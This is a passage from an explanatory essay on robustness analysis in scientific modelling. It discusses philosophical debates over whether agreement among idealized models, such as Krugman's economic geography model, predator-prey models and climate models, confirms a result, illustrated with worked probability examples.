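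is greater than 1. The term with (1 + μ) represents sales to the north, which shrink because the firm now has to ship goods there. The term with (1 − μ) represents sales in the south, which grow because only the firm's rivals have to ship goods there. The factor in front reflects the higher wage that workers demand for living where nearly all manufactured goods are imports.

With μ = 0.3, σ = 4 and t = 0.8, the expression is about 0.78, so the firm stays and industry remains concentrated. If half of every shipment melts (t = 0.5), the expression rises to 1.25 and the firm leaves. It also rises above 1, to 1.38, if t stays at 0.8 but σ is 10, which gives firms little power over prices. Industry therefore stays concentrated when transport is cheap and market power is strong. Krugman's result also requires high economies of scale, although in this model σ governs those too.

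Later economists replaced several of the tractability assumptions. In 2002, Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues used a quadratic utility function instead of CES and a linear transport cost instead of an iceberg cost. Others changed the production function so that firms employ both skilled and unskilled labour. In all of these models, industry still concentrates under the conditions that Krugman identified. The models share economies of scale, imperfect competition, transport costs and a mixture of mobile and immobile activities, which Kuorikoski and colleagues take to be the core.

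Other results did not hold under different simplifications. In Krugman's model, a small change in costs can abruptly shift the economy from an even spread to full concentration, and a temporary shock can have permanent effects. Diego Puga showed in 1999 that the transition becomes gradual if the growing region becomes congested or if firms differ from one another. In Ottaviano and colleagues' model, the transition is still abrupt, but temporary shocks do not have permanent effects.

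The main result also changes if farm goods are expensive to transport, whereas Krugman assumed they could be shipped for free. Food then costs more where industry has gathered, and industry can stay dispersed even when manufactured goods are cheap to ship. Kuorikoski and colleagues don't count this against the robust theorem, because the theorem holds only when other things are equal, and free transport of food is a Galilean assumption that removes a known interfering cause. Their position is consistent, but it makes the theorem less useful for prediction, because food costs money to ship in every real economy and a new railway makes it cheaper to ship both food and manufactured goods.

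### The idealizations that remain

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argued that philosophers had greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis. Their main objection concerns the idealizations that nobody replaces. Henry Horn, for example, modelled how some tree species succeed others in a forest. He showed that his result did not need the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he left other false assumptions in place. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that a family of models can't establish a causal mechanism until modellers have replaced every false assumption with a true one and still derived the result.

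Odenbaugh (2013) argues in *Robustness Redux* that replacing a simplification leads to a dilemma. If the new assumption is true, the modeller can rely on it and doesn't need robustness analysis. If it is another idealization, the result may still depend on a false assumption, which was the original worry.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, replied that no model could pass this test, because only reality is free of idealizations. By the same standard, they wrote, a model that puts the gravitational constant slightly too low would fail to represent gravity at all. This defeats the demand for a completely true model, but the example suits their argument because the effect of the error is easy to calculate. Their figure is 0.3% too low, and physicists know that this makes the calculated force 0.3% too small. Economists have no theory for calculating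 how much error the iceberg assumption causes.

The reply's more useful point is that confidence comes in degrees. Suppose a model has ten doubtful assumptions, each with an independent 5% chance of spoiling the result. The chance that none of them does is 60%. Showing that one is harmless raises it to 63%, and showing that five are harmless raises it to 77%. Horn's check therefore justified some more confidence in his result, though Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that testing a single assumption was not enough to make it credible.

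Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's other example comes from auctions. Suppose two bidders value a painting independently, each at some random amount up to €1 million, and want to maximize their expected gain. If the winner pays their own bid, each should bid half their valuation, and the seller receives a third of a million on average. If the winner pays the loser's bid instead, each should bid their full valuation, and the seller receives the same amount on average. The revenue equivalence theorem extends this result to many kinds of auction. But it fails if the valuations are not independent, for instance because both bidders have heard the same rumour that the painting is a fake.

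Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that independence is a substantial assumption here, and that they claim more confidence only where the substantial assumptions are credible. This is fair, but economists learned that the theorem depends on independence by working out what happens without it. Until someone does that work, it is easy to mistake an assumption that matters for a harmless one.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also thought that claims of independence between models were exaggerated. Modellers use the same tools, and they may choose assumptions to get the theorem they want. The 2012 reply is that only the false parts of the assumptions need to be independent. Iceberg and linear transport costs share the realistic idea that moving goods further costs more, but economists have no prior reason to think that both distort the result in the same way. Harris has since criticized the probabilistic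 argument behind this condition.

Kuorikoski and colleagues added that economists have an incentive to show that their rivals' results are fragile. They admitted they did not know whether publication favours robust results, and they partly shared the worry about fields in which everyone uses one framework.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis is a method of discovery that helps researchers write a template of the form "in some situation, feature F causes behaviour B", such as "in some situations, cheaper transport causes industry to concentrate". Researchers then have to find out where this is true. Kuorikoski and colleagues objected that researchers completing a template with no causal content of its own would have little to guide them besides fit with the data. But they accepted that any causal knowledge in the result was already implicit in the substantial assumptions,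 and they said that whether to use the word "confirmation" was "largely a terminological matter". The remaining dispute is over how much weight a result deserves before anyone has tested it.

### Can modellers change one assumption at a time?

Lisciandra (2017) raised a more practical problem in *Robustness Analysis and Tractability in Modeling*. Modellers often choose tractability assumptions because they work well together, so replacing one may mean rebuilding the model.

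With iceberg costs, for example, a 1% rise in the factory price raises the delivered price by 1% everywhere, so with σ = 4 a firm loses about 4% of its sales to near and distant customers alike. If a good instead leaves the factory at €8 and costs a fixed €2 to ship, a 1% rise in the factory price raises the delivered price by only 0.8%, and distant sales fall by about 3.2%. Firms would then want to charge near and distant customers different factory prices, and Krugman's simple equations would no longer hold.

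Ottaviano and colleagues had built a theoretical alternative to Krugman's model that doesn't use iceberg costs, so Lisciandra went too far when she wrote that none was available for comparison. But they also changed the utility function, which supports her main point. Their model shows that the result needs neither CES utility nor iceberg costs, but not whether it would hold if economists replaced only the iceberg costs.

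*Models Don't Decompose That Way* goes further, arguing that philosophers can't usually divide the best scientific models into an accurate part and an idealized part, because the idealizations distort the whole representation. If that is true of a model, modellers can't isolate a credible core and transfer its credibility to the result.

Lisciandra also distinguishes robustness analysis from de-idealization, which means replacing a false assumption with a more accurate one. If de-idealizing changes the result, the modeller should normally prefer the more accurate model. In *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, Fuller (2025) argues that many tractability assumptions should be de-idealized. Newton, for example, calculated each planet's orbit as if no other planet existed, because he lacked the mathematics to include the others. Once mathematicians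 had developed it, astronomers had no reason to try a different false assumption. Robustness analysis is more useful when no alternative is clearly best, as with the exact form of a utility function.

### When false assumptions cover the possibilities

Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, offered another answer to Odenbaugh's dilemma. They argued that modellers can sometimes discharge a set of idealizations together without replacing any of them with the truth. In one of their examples, a model of ocean waves may assume that the sea floor lies at a single depth, which is false everywhere. But modellers can vary the assumed depth across the full range found in the real floor. If the result stays the same, they have good reason to think that the false depth in any one model does not distort it.

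In the standard theory of water waves, for example, waves 100 metres long travel at about 12.5 metres per second whether the water is 50 or 5,000 metres deep. Depth matters much more for a tsunami, whose waves may be 200 kilometres long. A tsunami travels at about 200 metres per second in water 4,000 metres deep and about 100 metres per second in water 1,000 metres deep. A modeller who tried both depths would find that the tsunami's speed is not robust to depth.

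Modellers who use this method must still assume that the unevenness of the floor makes no difference, because every model in the set has a flat floor. Fuller and Schulz acknowledge that if the unevenness matters, the set has to include models with uneven floors. They claim only that idealizations sometimes cover the possibilities. Modellers can cover a range of depths because depth is a single number with known limits. But transport costs could follow infinitely many equations, and economists who have tried two have covered very little of that space.

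### Support from a model's other results

Even with all these defences, the result has no direct support from observations. Lehtinen (2017), in *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation*, explained how observations of something else might support it, using an example from the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. In the 1950s, scientists found streaks in the lava on the ocean floor whose direction depended on when the lava had erupted. The theory of continental drift could explain the streaks, and it also implied that the climate of any given place had changed over time. The streaks therefore supported the claim about past climates, even though that claim implies nothing about lava.

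In a family of models, the core serves as the general theory. Evidence for a tested result also supports an untested one if the core produces both, but not if the two results depend on different assumptions.

Leaving air out of the model of the falling ball barely affects its predicted speed after one second but makes its predicted speed after ten seconds far too high. The model also predicts that the ball falls 4.9 metres in the first second, and adding drag reduces this only to about 4.85 metres. A measurement of the speed at one second therefore supports the claim about distance, since both depend on gravity and neither depends much on the missing air. It gives almost no support to the predicted speed at ten seconds.

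Robustness analysis shows which results depend on which assumptions. Lehtinen, in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, adds that a model's failed predictions count less against a robust result if they were caused by false auxiliary assumptions that the result doesn't need. He discusses a climate model with some results that observations support and others that they contradict. Similarly, the endless cycles counted less against the Volterra principle once ecologists found that it did not depend on the assumptions behind them.

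The gain in credibility may be small. Lehtinen claims only that robustness can make a result more credible, and a result from a poor set of models may still be improbable. But this is the most promising of the defences, because it uses observations and explains which results they support.

### Learning from results that fail

Robustness analysis would be worth doing even if it never confirmed anything. Houkes and colleagues point out that it can help researchers choose which causal hypotheses to pursue and specify the conditions under which to test them. For example, the work on farm goods gives anyone studying the location of industry a reason to record the cost of shipping food.

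Results that fail when the simplifications change can be especially informative. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) ran simulations that weakened the idealizations in Philip Kitcher's and Michael Strevens's models of how scientists divide themselves among research projects. The models' original results did not hold, and under some conditions they reversed.

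Another case concerns how much scientists should communicate. In 2010, Kevin Zollman published simulations in which scientists try to find the better of two theories and share their results through a network. Groups with fewer links took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better theory. In a well-connected group, an unlucky run of results reaches everyone, and if everyone then abandons the better theory, nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

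A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients, and three teams each try it on ten. A team gives up if it sees fewer than half the patients cured. If the teams pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that fewer than 15 of the 30 patients recover and all three teams give up. If they work separately, each team has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only about 0.5%. At least one team will almost certainly continue, although the teams may disagree for some time.

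According to Houkes and colleagues, Zollman's results also held in several simulations with a different framework, in which scientists search a landscape of possible theories. This looked like representational robustness. But in 2018, AnneMarie Borg and colleagues reported that the results did not reappear when they rebuilt the simulation around the exchange of arguments. They traced the failure to assumptions in their model that the earlier ones lacked. In 2020, Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja took a related approach, changing Zollman's model so that scientists no longer abandon a theory as soon as its rival looks better.

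A research funder who had read Borg and colleagues' work would need to know whether scientists were mainly sharing data or criticizing one another's arguments before concluding that they should share less. A funder who had read only the earlier simulations might have concluded this without checking. These studies don't establish how real scientists should communicate.

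## Can models be independent in the way that probability requires?

Suppose two strangers each tell the police that a getaway car's number plate ended in 472. If both had misremembered, and each was equally likely to give any of the 999 wrong endings, the chance of their making the same mistake would be about one in a thousand. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence that the plate ended in 472. If they had compared notes first, the second report would add little.

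Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives a similar example. Someone steps on several scales from different manufacturers, and they all show 300 pounds, far more than expected. Any one scale may be faulty, but there is no reason to think they all have the same fault, so the person should believe the reading. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni wanted to extend this reasoning to models that make different false assumptions. Whether they can depends on what it means for models to be independent.

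### Contradictory models, matching results

Two statements are logically independent if the truth or falsity of one doesn't determine whether the other is true. Rival models of the same system are not independent in this sense. One of Weisberg's predator-prey models lets the prey grow without limit when there are no predators, and another caps the prey population. If either were entirely true of some lake, the other would be false, whereas two scales can both be in working order.

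The philosopher James Justus encountered this problem in 2012 when he examined Elisabeth Lloyd's argument that agreement among climate models supports their common core. According to Harris, Justus tried to apply Branden Fitelson's account, on which two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis more together than either does alone if each supports it and neither affects how much support the other gives. The argument failed when Justus treated climate models as the evidence. Each model assumes the core, and assuming something is not evidence for it. Incompatible models also can't both be true, so the probability of the core given two of them is undefined.

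Harris blames these difficulties on treating the models themselves as evidence, when the evidence should be the fact that a model gives a certain result. Two models can give the same result even if they can't both be true. Dethier gives the same answer to Cartwright, who had contrasted rival models with instruments. Newton's physics and Einstein's general relativity contradict each other, but they give almost identical and extremely accurate predictions for a wide range of phenomena.

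The relevant kind of independence is therefore probabilistic. Let H be the claim about the world, and let R₁ and R₂ be the facts that two models show the result. The models are probabilistically independent if, given whether H is true, one model's result does not change the probability of the other's. In symbols,

P(R₁ and R₂ | H) = P(R₁ | H) × P(R₂ | H),

and the same equation holds with "not H" in place of H.

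The condition "given whether H is true" is essential. Readings from two good scales are strongly correlated, because both depend on the person's weight. But once we know the weight, one reading gives no further information about the other, unless the scales share a fault.

### How a shared idealization limits agreement

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

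Suppose each model is certain to show the result if the claim is true and has a 0.3 probability of showing it if the claim is false. These invented figures represent a modeller's uncertainty before working through the models. If the models are independent, the probability that all n show the result when the claim is false is 0.3ⁿ, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.3ⁿ. This ratio is about 3.3 for one model, 37 for three and 412 for five.

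Now suppose that all the models share an idealization, and that there is a 0.1 probability that it makes every one of them show the result regardless of the truth. If it doesn't, the models behave as before. The likelihood ratio becomes

1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ).

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays at 0.1. The ratio therefore never passes 10, the inverse of 0.1.

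| Models that agree | Likelihood ratio if independent | Probability of the claim, from even odds | Likelihood ratio with the shared idealization | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 77% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 37 | 97% | 8.0 | 89% |
| 5 | 412 | 99.8% | 9.8 | 90.7% |
| No limit | No limit | Approaches 100% | Below 10 | Below 91% |

If the claim starts with a probability of 10%, no number of these models can raise it above 53%. Three models give a likelihood ratio of 8.0. Adding more models with the same idealization can raise the ratio to at most 10, whereas showing that the idealization is harmless would raise it to 37. A modeller who already has three models would therefore do better to investigate the idealization than to build more models.

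This calculation relies on two premises, both of which critics have attacked. The relevance premise is that a model is more likely to produce the result if the claim is true. The independence premise is that, apart from any shared idealization represented in the formula, the models' results are independent given whether the claim is true.

### Harris's argument against independence

Kuorikoski and colleagues proposed that whether a result follows from one model should be roughly independent of whether it follows from another, given that the result is true of the real system. Harris replies that the models can't be independent in this way because they share a core.

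Suppose an ecologist knows that a pesticide increased the prey and reduced the predators in an orchard, but doesn't know why. She thinks there is a 50% chance that negative coupling, in which predators reduce prey and prey increase predators, tends to produce this effect. If it does, she gives each model with negative coupling an 80% chance of showing the effect, and if it doesn't, a 20% chance. Before working through any models, she therefore gives each a 50% chance. If the first model shows the effect, her confidence that negative coupling tends to produce it rises to 80%, and the chance she gives the second model rises to 68%. The models' results are therefore not independent, even though she already knew that the effect was real.

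This dependence comes from the core, so it would remain even if the models shared no false assumptions. Scales are different because people already know that scales respond to weight. Someone who knows their own weight learns nothing from one scale about what another will show.

Harris also finds a gap in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's proof, which Kuorikoski and colleagues cite. The proof assumes that unreliable instruments give random readings. But three thermometers on a sunny wall may all show 35 °C because they are accurately measuring the hot wall instead of the air. Their agreement then doesn't indicate that they are reliable guides to the air temperature. To apply the proof to models, one would have to show that unreliable models don't share a bias of this kind.

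Lehtinen, one of the economists' original defenders, replied in 2026 that Harris's argument is cogent only if one accepts his own rule, under which deriving a result from a new set of assumptions raises confidence in the role of each assumption used. In the example, the ecologist expects more of the second model because she learned something about negative coupling from the first. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we learn nothing from derivations. It doesn't restore independence, but Lehtinen doesn't try to, and his account doesn't rely on that premise.

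### A weaker kind of independence

Harris then considers a better version of the argument, which tests the robust theorem, "in the real world, the result depends on the core", instead of the claim that "the result is true of the real system". The models' results now need to be independent given whether this theorem is true. An ecologist who already knows that negative coupling produces the effect will expect every model with negative coupling to show it, so seeing it in one model will do little to change her expectations about the next.

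Harris thinks this version also fails in most cases, if not all. Models usually share many tractability assumptions as well as the core. Even someone who knows that the theorem is true may wonder whether those assumptions will prevent a model from showing the result. If one model shows it, others that share the assumptions become more likely to show it too.

Weisberg and Reisman's simulation of individual animals may be an exception. Kuorikoski and colleagues argued that it replaces practically all the tractability assumptions in the predator-prey equations. Harris allows that the weaker kind of independence might be plausible in such a case, but then the argument would apply to very few actual comparisons.

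Another of her objections applies even when models share no tractability assumptions. Suppose two models use different equations for how much a predator catches. Exactly one equation is adequate, and each is equally likely to be that one. The adequate equation is certain to give the expected effect, while the other has a 50% chance of doing so. Before either result is known, each model has a 75% chance of showing the effect. If the first model shows it, its equation is more likely to be the adequate one, so the second model's chance falls to 67%. The rivalry between the models therefore makes their results dependent, even though it seemed irrelevant when we looked only at the results.

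This objection is weaker when the result concerns only the direction of a change, such as "prey increase". Several equations may get the direction right even if only one gives accurate numbers, so the success of one is no reason to expect the others to fail.

The theorem may also fail to describe any real system. The original Lotka-Volterra model implies that a predator's catch can grow without limit as prey become more common. Harris notes that one could class this as a Galilean assumption, since it leaves out satiation. In Kuorikoski and colleagues' argument, modellers hold Galilean assumptions fixed while varying the tractability assumptions. But a principle that holds only for predators with unlimited appetites is not about real predators, however many tractability assumptions modellers vary. Weisberg did replace this assumption in a model that includes satiation, so the problem is more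 serious for results that nobody has checked this way.

### Different methods are not enough

Scientists often judge independence by whether methods use different materials, instruments or theories. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this ontic independence and argue that it doesn't guarantee that combining evidence will strengthen the support for a hypothesis. Their paper is about empirical evidence and sets models aside, but its reasoning about probability matters for models too.

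In one of their examples, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40%. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues lower the probability to 33%. The detective used unrelated tests for hair and blood, but hair colour and blood type were correlated among the suspects.

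Stegenga and Menon show that this can't happen if each piece of evidence supports the hypothesis and the pieces are probabilistically independent given whether the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratios then multiply. If hair colour and blood type had been independent within each group, the two clues would have raised the probability to 69%.

They acknowledge that this condition is demanding and that researchers often can't tell whether it holds. They also think it justifies less than many philosophers have claimed. It guarantees that a second piece of evidence adds support, but not that the combined evidence makes the hypothesis credible.

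Shared assumptions are a common reason the condition fails. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw a structure inside bacteria that they called the mesosome. They had tried several ways of preserving the cells, but the evidence still relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. Most scientists eventually concluded that the mesosome was an artifact.

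Researchers can reach a true conclusion even when all their evidence rests on a shared assumption. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacterium into another. Critics objected that all six depended on the same method of purifying the substance, which might have left up to 5% protein in it. The critics had identified a real weakness in the evidence, although the conclusion was correct.

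Stegenga and Menon think a shared assumption is harmless if researchers can be almost certain of it. An idealization can't meet this standard, because researchers know it is false. For models, the equivalent is being almost certain that the idealization isn't producing the result. In the earlier calculation, reducing the probability that the idealization is producing the result from 0.1 to 0.001 would raise the limit on the likelihood ratio from 10 to 1,000.

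### Does agreement need independence at all?

Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, deny that robustness requires independence. They attribute this requirement to Stegenga and Menon, who say they have shown only that independence is sufficient. Either way, Casini and Landes prove that agreement between models can provide confirmation even when the models share uncertain assumptions.

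Their example comes from finance. Extreme price movements are more common in financial markets than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent periods tend to cluster. Standard economic theory, in which all traders have the same rational expectations, has trouble explaining these patterns. The hypothesis under test is that differences among traders are necessary to produce them.

Two different models support it. In one, traders switch between following an asset's underlying value and following trends and opinions, much as particles in a fluid change state. In the other, each trader has 100 rules for forecasting prices, discards unsuccessful ones and develops new ones through a process modelled on natural selection. Both models reproduce the patterns, and they share some simplifications, such as giving every trader a portfolio of one stock and one bond.

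Casini and Landes represent the hypothesis, the assumptions and the results in a network of probabilities. They prove that the probability of the hypothesis can approach 100% as more models succeed, even if the models share an assumption that may or may not resemble reality. This is consistent with the limit of 91% in the earlier calculation, because the calculation does not meet a condition of the proof. Each success must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, *whether or not* the shared assumption resembles reality. In the calculation, when the shared idealization takes effect, every model shows the result whether the hypothesis is true or false.

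The limit disappears if the idealization only makes a false result more likely. Suppose that, when it takes effect and the claim is false, each model has a 0.9 probability of showing the result, independently of the others. The likelihood ratio for n models is then

1/(0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ).

The ratio is about 10 for three models, 16 for five and 29 for ten, and it grows without limit as models are added. But ten fully independent models would have given a ratio of about 170,000, so the shared idealization still removes most of the value of the agreement.

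Which calculation applies depends on how the idealization affects the result. If the result follows logically from assumptions that all the models share, every model will show it, and the limit applies. This happened with the three models of a falling ball that all left out the air. If the idealization only makes the result more likely in each simulation, further models can help.

Casini and Landes also report that another agreeing model can sometimes reduce the support for a hypothesis. Suppose that a shared idealization again has a 0.1 probability of forcing the result. If it doesn't force the result, each model has only a 0.2 probability of showing it when the hypothesis is true and 0.05 when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.9 when one model shows the result, 1.3 when two do, and almost 1 when five do, which means almost no support. Without the idealization, the result would be rare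 in these models, so a long run of agreement suggests that the idealization is responsible.

On this account, models adjusted until they reproduce the known facts give the hypothesis almost no support, because they would have reproduced those facts whether or not the hypothesis was true. Models can also count against the hypothesis. If a model with identical, rational traders reproduced the same patterns, that would suggest that differences among traders are not necessary to produce them.

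More controversially, Casini and Landes prove that testing the same assumptions again sometimes provides more confirmation than varying them. Repeated success can show that a method is reliable, which may be worth more than a success with a new method. Lehtinen objects that repeating a derivation gives no new information. This is true of derivations, but for Casini and Landes, a success means that a model's output matches real market data, and comparing an old model with a new period of trading is a new test. Their result is therefore partly about empirical testing and gives little help to someone who has only a set of equations.

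### Are instruments any different?

Dethier accepts that shared idealizations weaken the evidence provided by agreement among models, but denies that this is a special problem for models. Experiments can also share a faulty instrument or a doubtful assumption, as in the mesosome case. He thinks philosophers have tended to compare the most impressive agreement among experiments, such as that in Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, with agreement among models that differ very little.

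He uses a general formula that covers both cases and doesn't assume independence. For two results,

joint likelihood ratio = (S given H)/(S given not H) × LR₁ × LR₂,

where LR₁ and LR₂ are the likelihood ratios of the separate results. S measures how closely the results are correlated. It is the probability that both occur, divided by the product of their separate probabilities. If they are independent, S is 1.

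In the original example with a shared idealization, each model alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. S is 1 if the claim is true and about 1.32 if it is false, so two models give

(1/1.32) × 2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 5.5.

Independent models of the same quality would have given 7.3. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be without the idealization, but two models are still better than one. So even if Harris is right that independence almost never holds exactly, it does not follow that agreement is worthless. Its value depends on how strongly the results are correlated, which modellers can seldom measure. Dethier himself thinks the gain from one more agreeing model is often very hard to estimate.

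Dethier's argument depends more heavily on the relevance premise, that a model is more likely to show a result if the result is true. He considers it undeniable that a model's output can be evidence about the world, because so much successful science relies on such evidence. Harris is more doubtful, because the facts don't cause a model's result the way they cause an instrument's reading. If the models all contain false assumptions, their agreement on a result may be just as puzzling when the result is true as when it is false.

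If each model had a 0.3 probability of showing the result whether or not the claim was true, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a hundred independent models would leave the odds unchanged. The figure of 412 for five models came from assuming that each model was certain to show the result if the claim was true.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, explains what would justify that kind of assumption. The truth of a claim can't by itself explain why models agree on it. The models must also be adequate for finding out whether it is true, and "not by mere luck". She now compares models to instruments such as a scale, whose reading depends on both the person's weight and the scale's working properly. Her requirement is close to Dethier's own condition, that there be good reason to think a model is well built.

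They still differ on how readily one may assume this. Harris wants a justification in each case. Dethier points out that modellers can justify the assumption without removing every idealization, because a record of accurate predictions about similar questions is also a reason to trust the next result.

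## Can robustness confirm by ruling out rival explanations?

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed through a microscope that pollen grains in water kept moving. He checked that currents and evaporation weren't responsible. The grains came from *Clarkia pulchella*, whose pollen is unusually large and cylindrical, so he suspected that the motion was peculiar to that plant. But pollen of other shapes, from other plants, moved the same way. Perhaps a sexual drive in pollen, or a vital force in living matter, caused the motion. Brown then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too.

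Over the following decades, physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted, though it varied with particle size and the liquid's temperature. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained it by the particles' random collisions with the liquid's molecules. Perrin, the physicist known for measuring Avogadro's number, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the cause had to be movements within the liquid.

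In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach used this case to argue that philosophers had been wrong to look for independence. The experiments with pollen and with powdered minerals differed in almost nothing but the particles, so a flaw in one would probably have affected the other. And if a vital force did move the grains, seeing one kind of pollen move would make it more likely that the next kind would. The experiments would therefore not be independent if Einstein's explanation were false. Yet Perrin was right to cite both, because minerals aren't alive and so a vital force couldn't explain their motion. For Schupbach, a new way of detecting a result is valuable if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ways did not.

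### Five conditions

Schupbach lists five conditions for a successful step in a robustness analysis. H is the target hypothesis, which researchers hope to confirm, and H′ is a rival.

1. Past detections: researchers have already detected the result in one or more ways.
2. Success: H explains those detections, but so does H′.
3. Competition: H and H′ can't both be true, or accepting H′ leaves H with nothing to explain.
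4. Discrimination: there is a new way of looking for the result. H would strongly explain finding it this way, and H′ would strongly explain not finding it.
5. New detection: researchers look, and they find the result.

In Brown's case, H is Einstein's explanation, that collisions move the pollen, and H′ is that a vital force does. Collisions and a vital force could both exist, but the explanations compete because either would be enough to explain why pollen moves. Of the two, only collisions would also move powdered stone.

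To make "strongly explain" precise, Schupbach uses a measure that he developed with the philosopher Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis H to explain a detection R is

[P(H | R) − P(H | not R)] / [P(H | R) + P(H | not R)],

where all the probabilities take the earlier detections into account. The measure is 1 if H guarantees R, 0 if R makes no difference to the probability of H, and −1 if H rules R out. A hypothesis strongly explains a detection if the measure is close to 1.

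Suppose that, after the pollen experiments, someone gives Einstein's explanation a probability of 30%, the vital force 50% and all other explanations together 20%, and assumes that only one is correct. The vital force gives powdered stone a 1% chance of moving, and each of the others gives it a 99% chance. Overall, the chance that the powder moves is then 50%. If it does, the probability of Einstein's explanation rises to 59.4%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.6%. The explanatory power is therefore

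(0.594 − 0.006)/(0.594 + 0.006) = 0.98.

The vital force hypothesis has the same power to explain the powder staying still. When the powder moves, the probability of this hypothesis drops from 50% to 1%.

Schupbach shows that the gain depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier detections. When the discrimination condition holds, Bayes' theorem implies that the probability of H rises to at least about

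P(H)/(1 − P(H′)).

Eliminating a rival with a probability of 50% roughly doubles the probability of H. If the vital force had started at 5% and the other rivals at a combined 65%, the moving powder would have raised the probability of Einstein's explanation only from 30% to about 32%. Refuting an improbable rival adds little support, however different the new experiment looks.

### From pollen to models

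Schupbach claims that his account applies equally well to models, and uses the Volterra principle as an example. Suppose that a predator-prey model conforms to the principle but assumes that prey can't take cover. A critic could suggest that this assumption produces the result. If the critic is right, a model in which prey can take cover shouldn't conform to the principle. If it does, this rules out the critic's explanation, even if the two models are otherwise identical.

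Schupbach requires the new detection to be almost certain if the target hypothesis is true. Lehtinen has recently objected that a modeller could be this confident only if the change of assumption already seemed harmless, in which case making the change would teach the modeller almost nothing.

The objection doesn't hold in general, because Schupbach requires near-certainty only assuming the hypothesis is true. In the example above, the powder was 99% likely to move if Einstein was right but only 50% likely overall, so its motion was informative. Lehtinen has a better case when a model contains several doubtful assumptions, because even a modeller who supposes that the core tends to produce the result may worry that a new assumption will interfere with it.

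Confirmation doesn't require near-certainty. A new detection raises the probability of a hypothesis whenever the detection is more probable given that hypothesis than it was overall. With the same starting probabilities as before, suppose the chance of detecting the result is 80% if the target hypothesis is true, 30% if the rival is true and 50% otherwise. Detecting it then raises the probability of the target hypothesis from 30% to 49%.

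In *Philosophy and Climate Science* (2018), the philosopher Eric Winsberg extends Schupbach's account to climate science. His example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average global temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Suppose a simulation gives a sensitivity above 2 °C. The real sensitivity may be above 2 °C, or the result may be an artifact of the simulation's coarse grid. Winsberg suggests halving the grid size, then halving it again. If the result stays the same, the grid becomes a much less plausible explanation.

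The result might also be an artifact of how the simulation represents clouds. Climate models typically divide the world into cells 50 to 100 kilometres across, and the processes that form clouds are much smaller. Modellers therefore use a parameterization, a set of equations that estimates the effect of clouds from conditions averaged over each cell. They are unsure which equations to use and which numbers to put in them. Winsberg proposes trying a rival parameterization and seeing whether the sensitivity stays above 2 °C. He adds that deciding when modellers have tried enough parameterizations takes judgement.

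In *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, Winsberg applies the same reasoning to real-world data as well as simulations, since both have helped to narrow estimates of climate sensitivity. In *What does robustness teach us in climate science* (2021), Winsberg again defends the explanatory account as the best way to understand the value of varied evidence in this field.

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier argues that agreement among models is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses being compared exclude one another. For example, if ten models give climate sensitivities between 2.5 and 5 °C, they all agree that the sensitivity is above 2 °C but not that it is above 3 °C. Both claims could be true, so the disagreement about 3 °C is no reason to think that the true value lies between 2 and 3 °C.

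### What would explain agreement between models?

Harris accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brownian motion, where real particles moved and the hypothesis described a real cause of their motion. But suppose that several epidemic models all imply that some intervention will eradicate the disease. We would then have to explain the behaviour of the models. The intervention's success in the real world can't explain it, because the equations would imply the same thing whether or not the intervention worked.

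Harris therefore thinks that the target hypothesis must include both the claim that the intervention will work and the claim that the models are adequate, not by mere luck, for finding out whether it will. Schupbach had made a similar addition in passing when he wrote that the Volterra principle explains a model's behaviour in conjunction with the hypothesis that the model is accurate. Harris and Schupbach disagree about whether the longer hypothesis can meet the five conditions.

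The words "not by mere luck" are needed because a model can be adequate by accident. For example, it might assume that the liver breaks down a drug, when in fact the kidneys remove it, and still give the right concentration in the blood. If models are adequate only in this way, the longer hypothesis just joins two unrelated claims, and evidence for one needn't support the other. The researcher must have some reason to think that the models capture what matters for the result, or that their false assumptions don't affect it.

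The rival hypothesis has to imply that the next model won't produce the result. The only plausible rival Harris can think of is that the result depends on the assumption that the next model replaces.

She then argues that no researcher can have both a plausible target and a plausible rival when the models make incompatible assumptions about the world. For example, two climate simulations might use different cloud parameterizations and both give a sensitivity above 2 °C.

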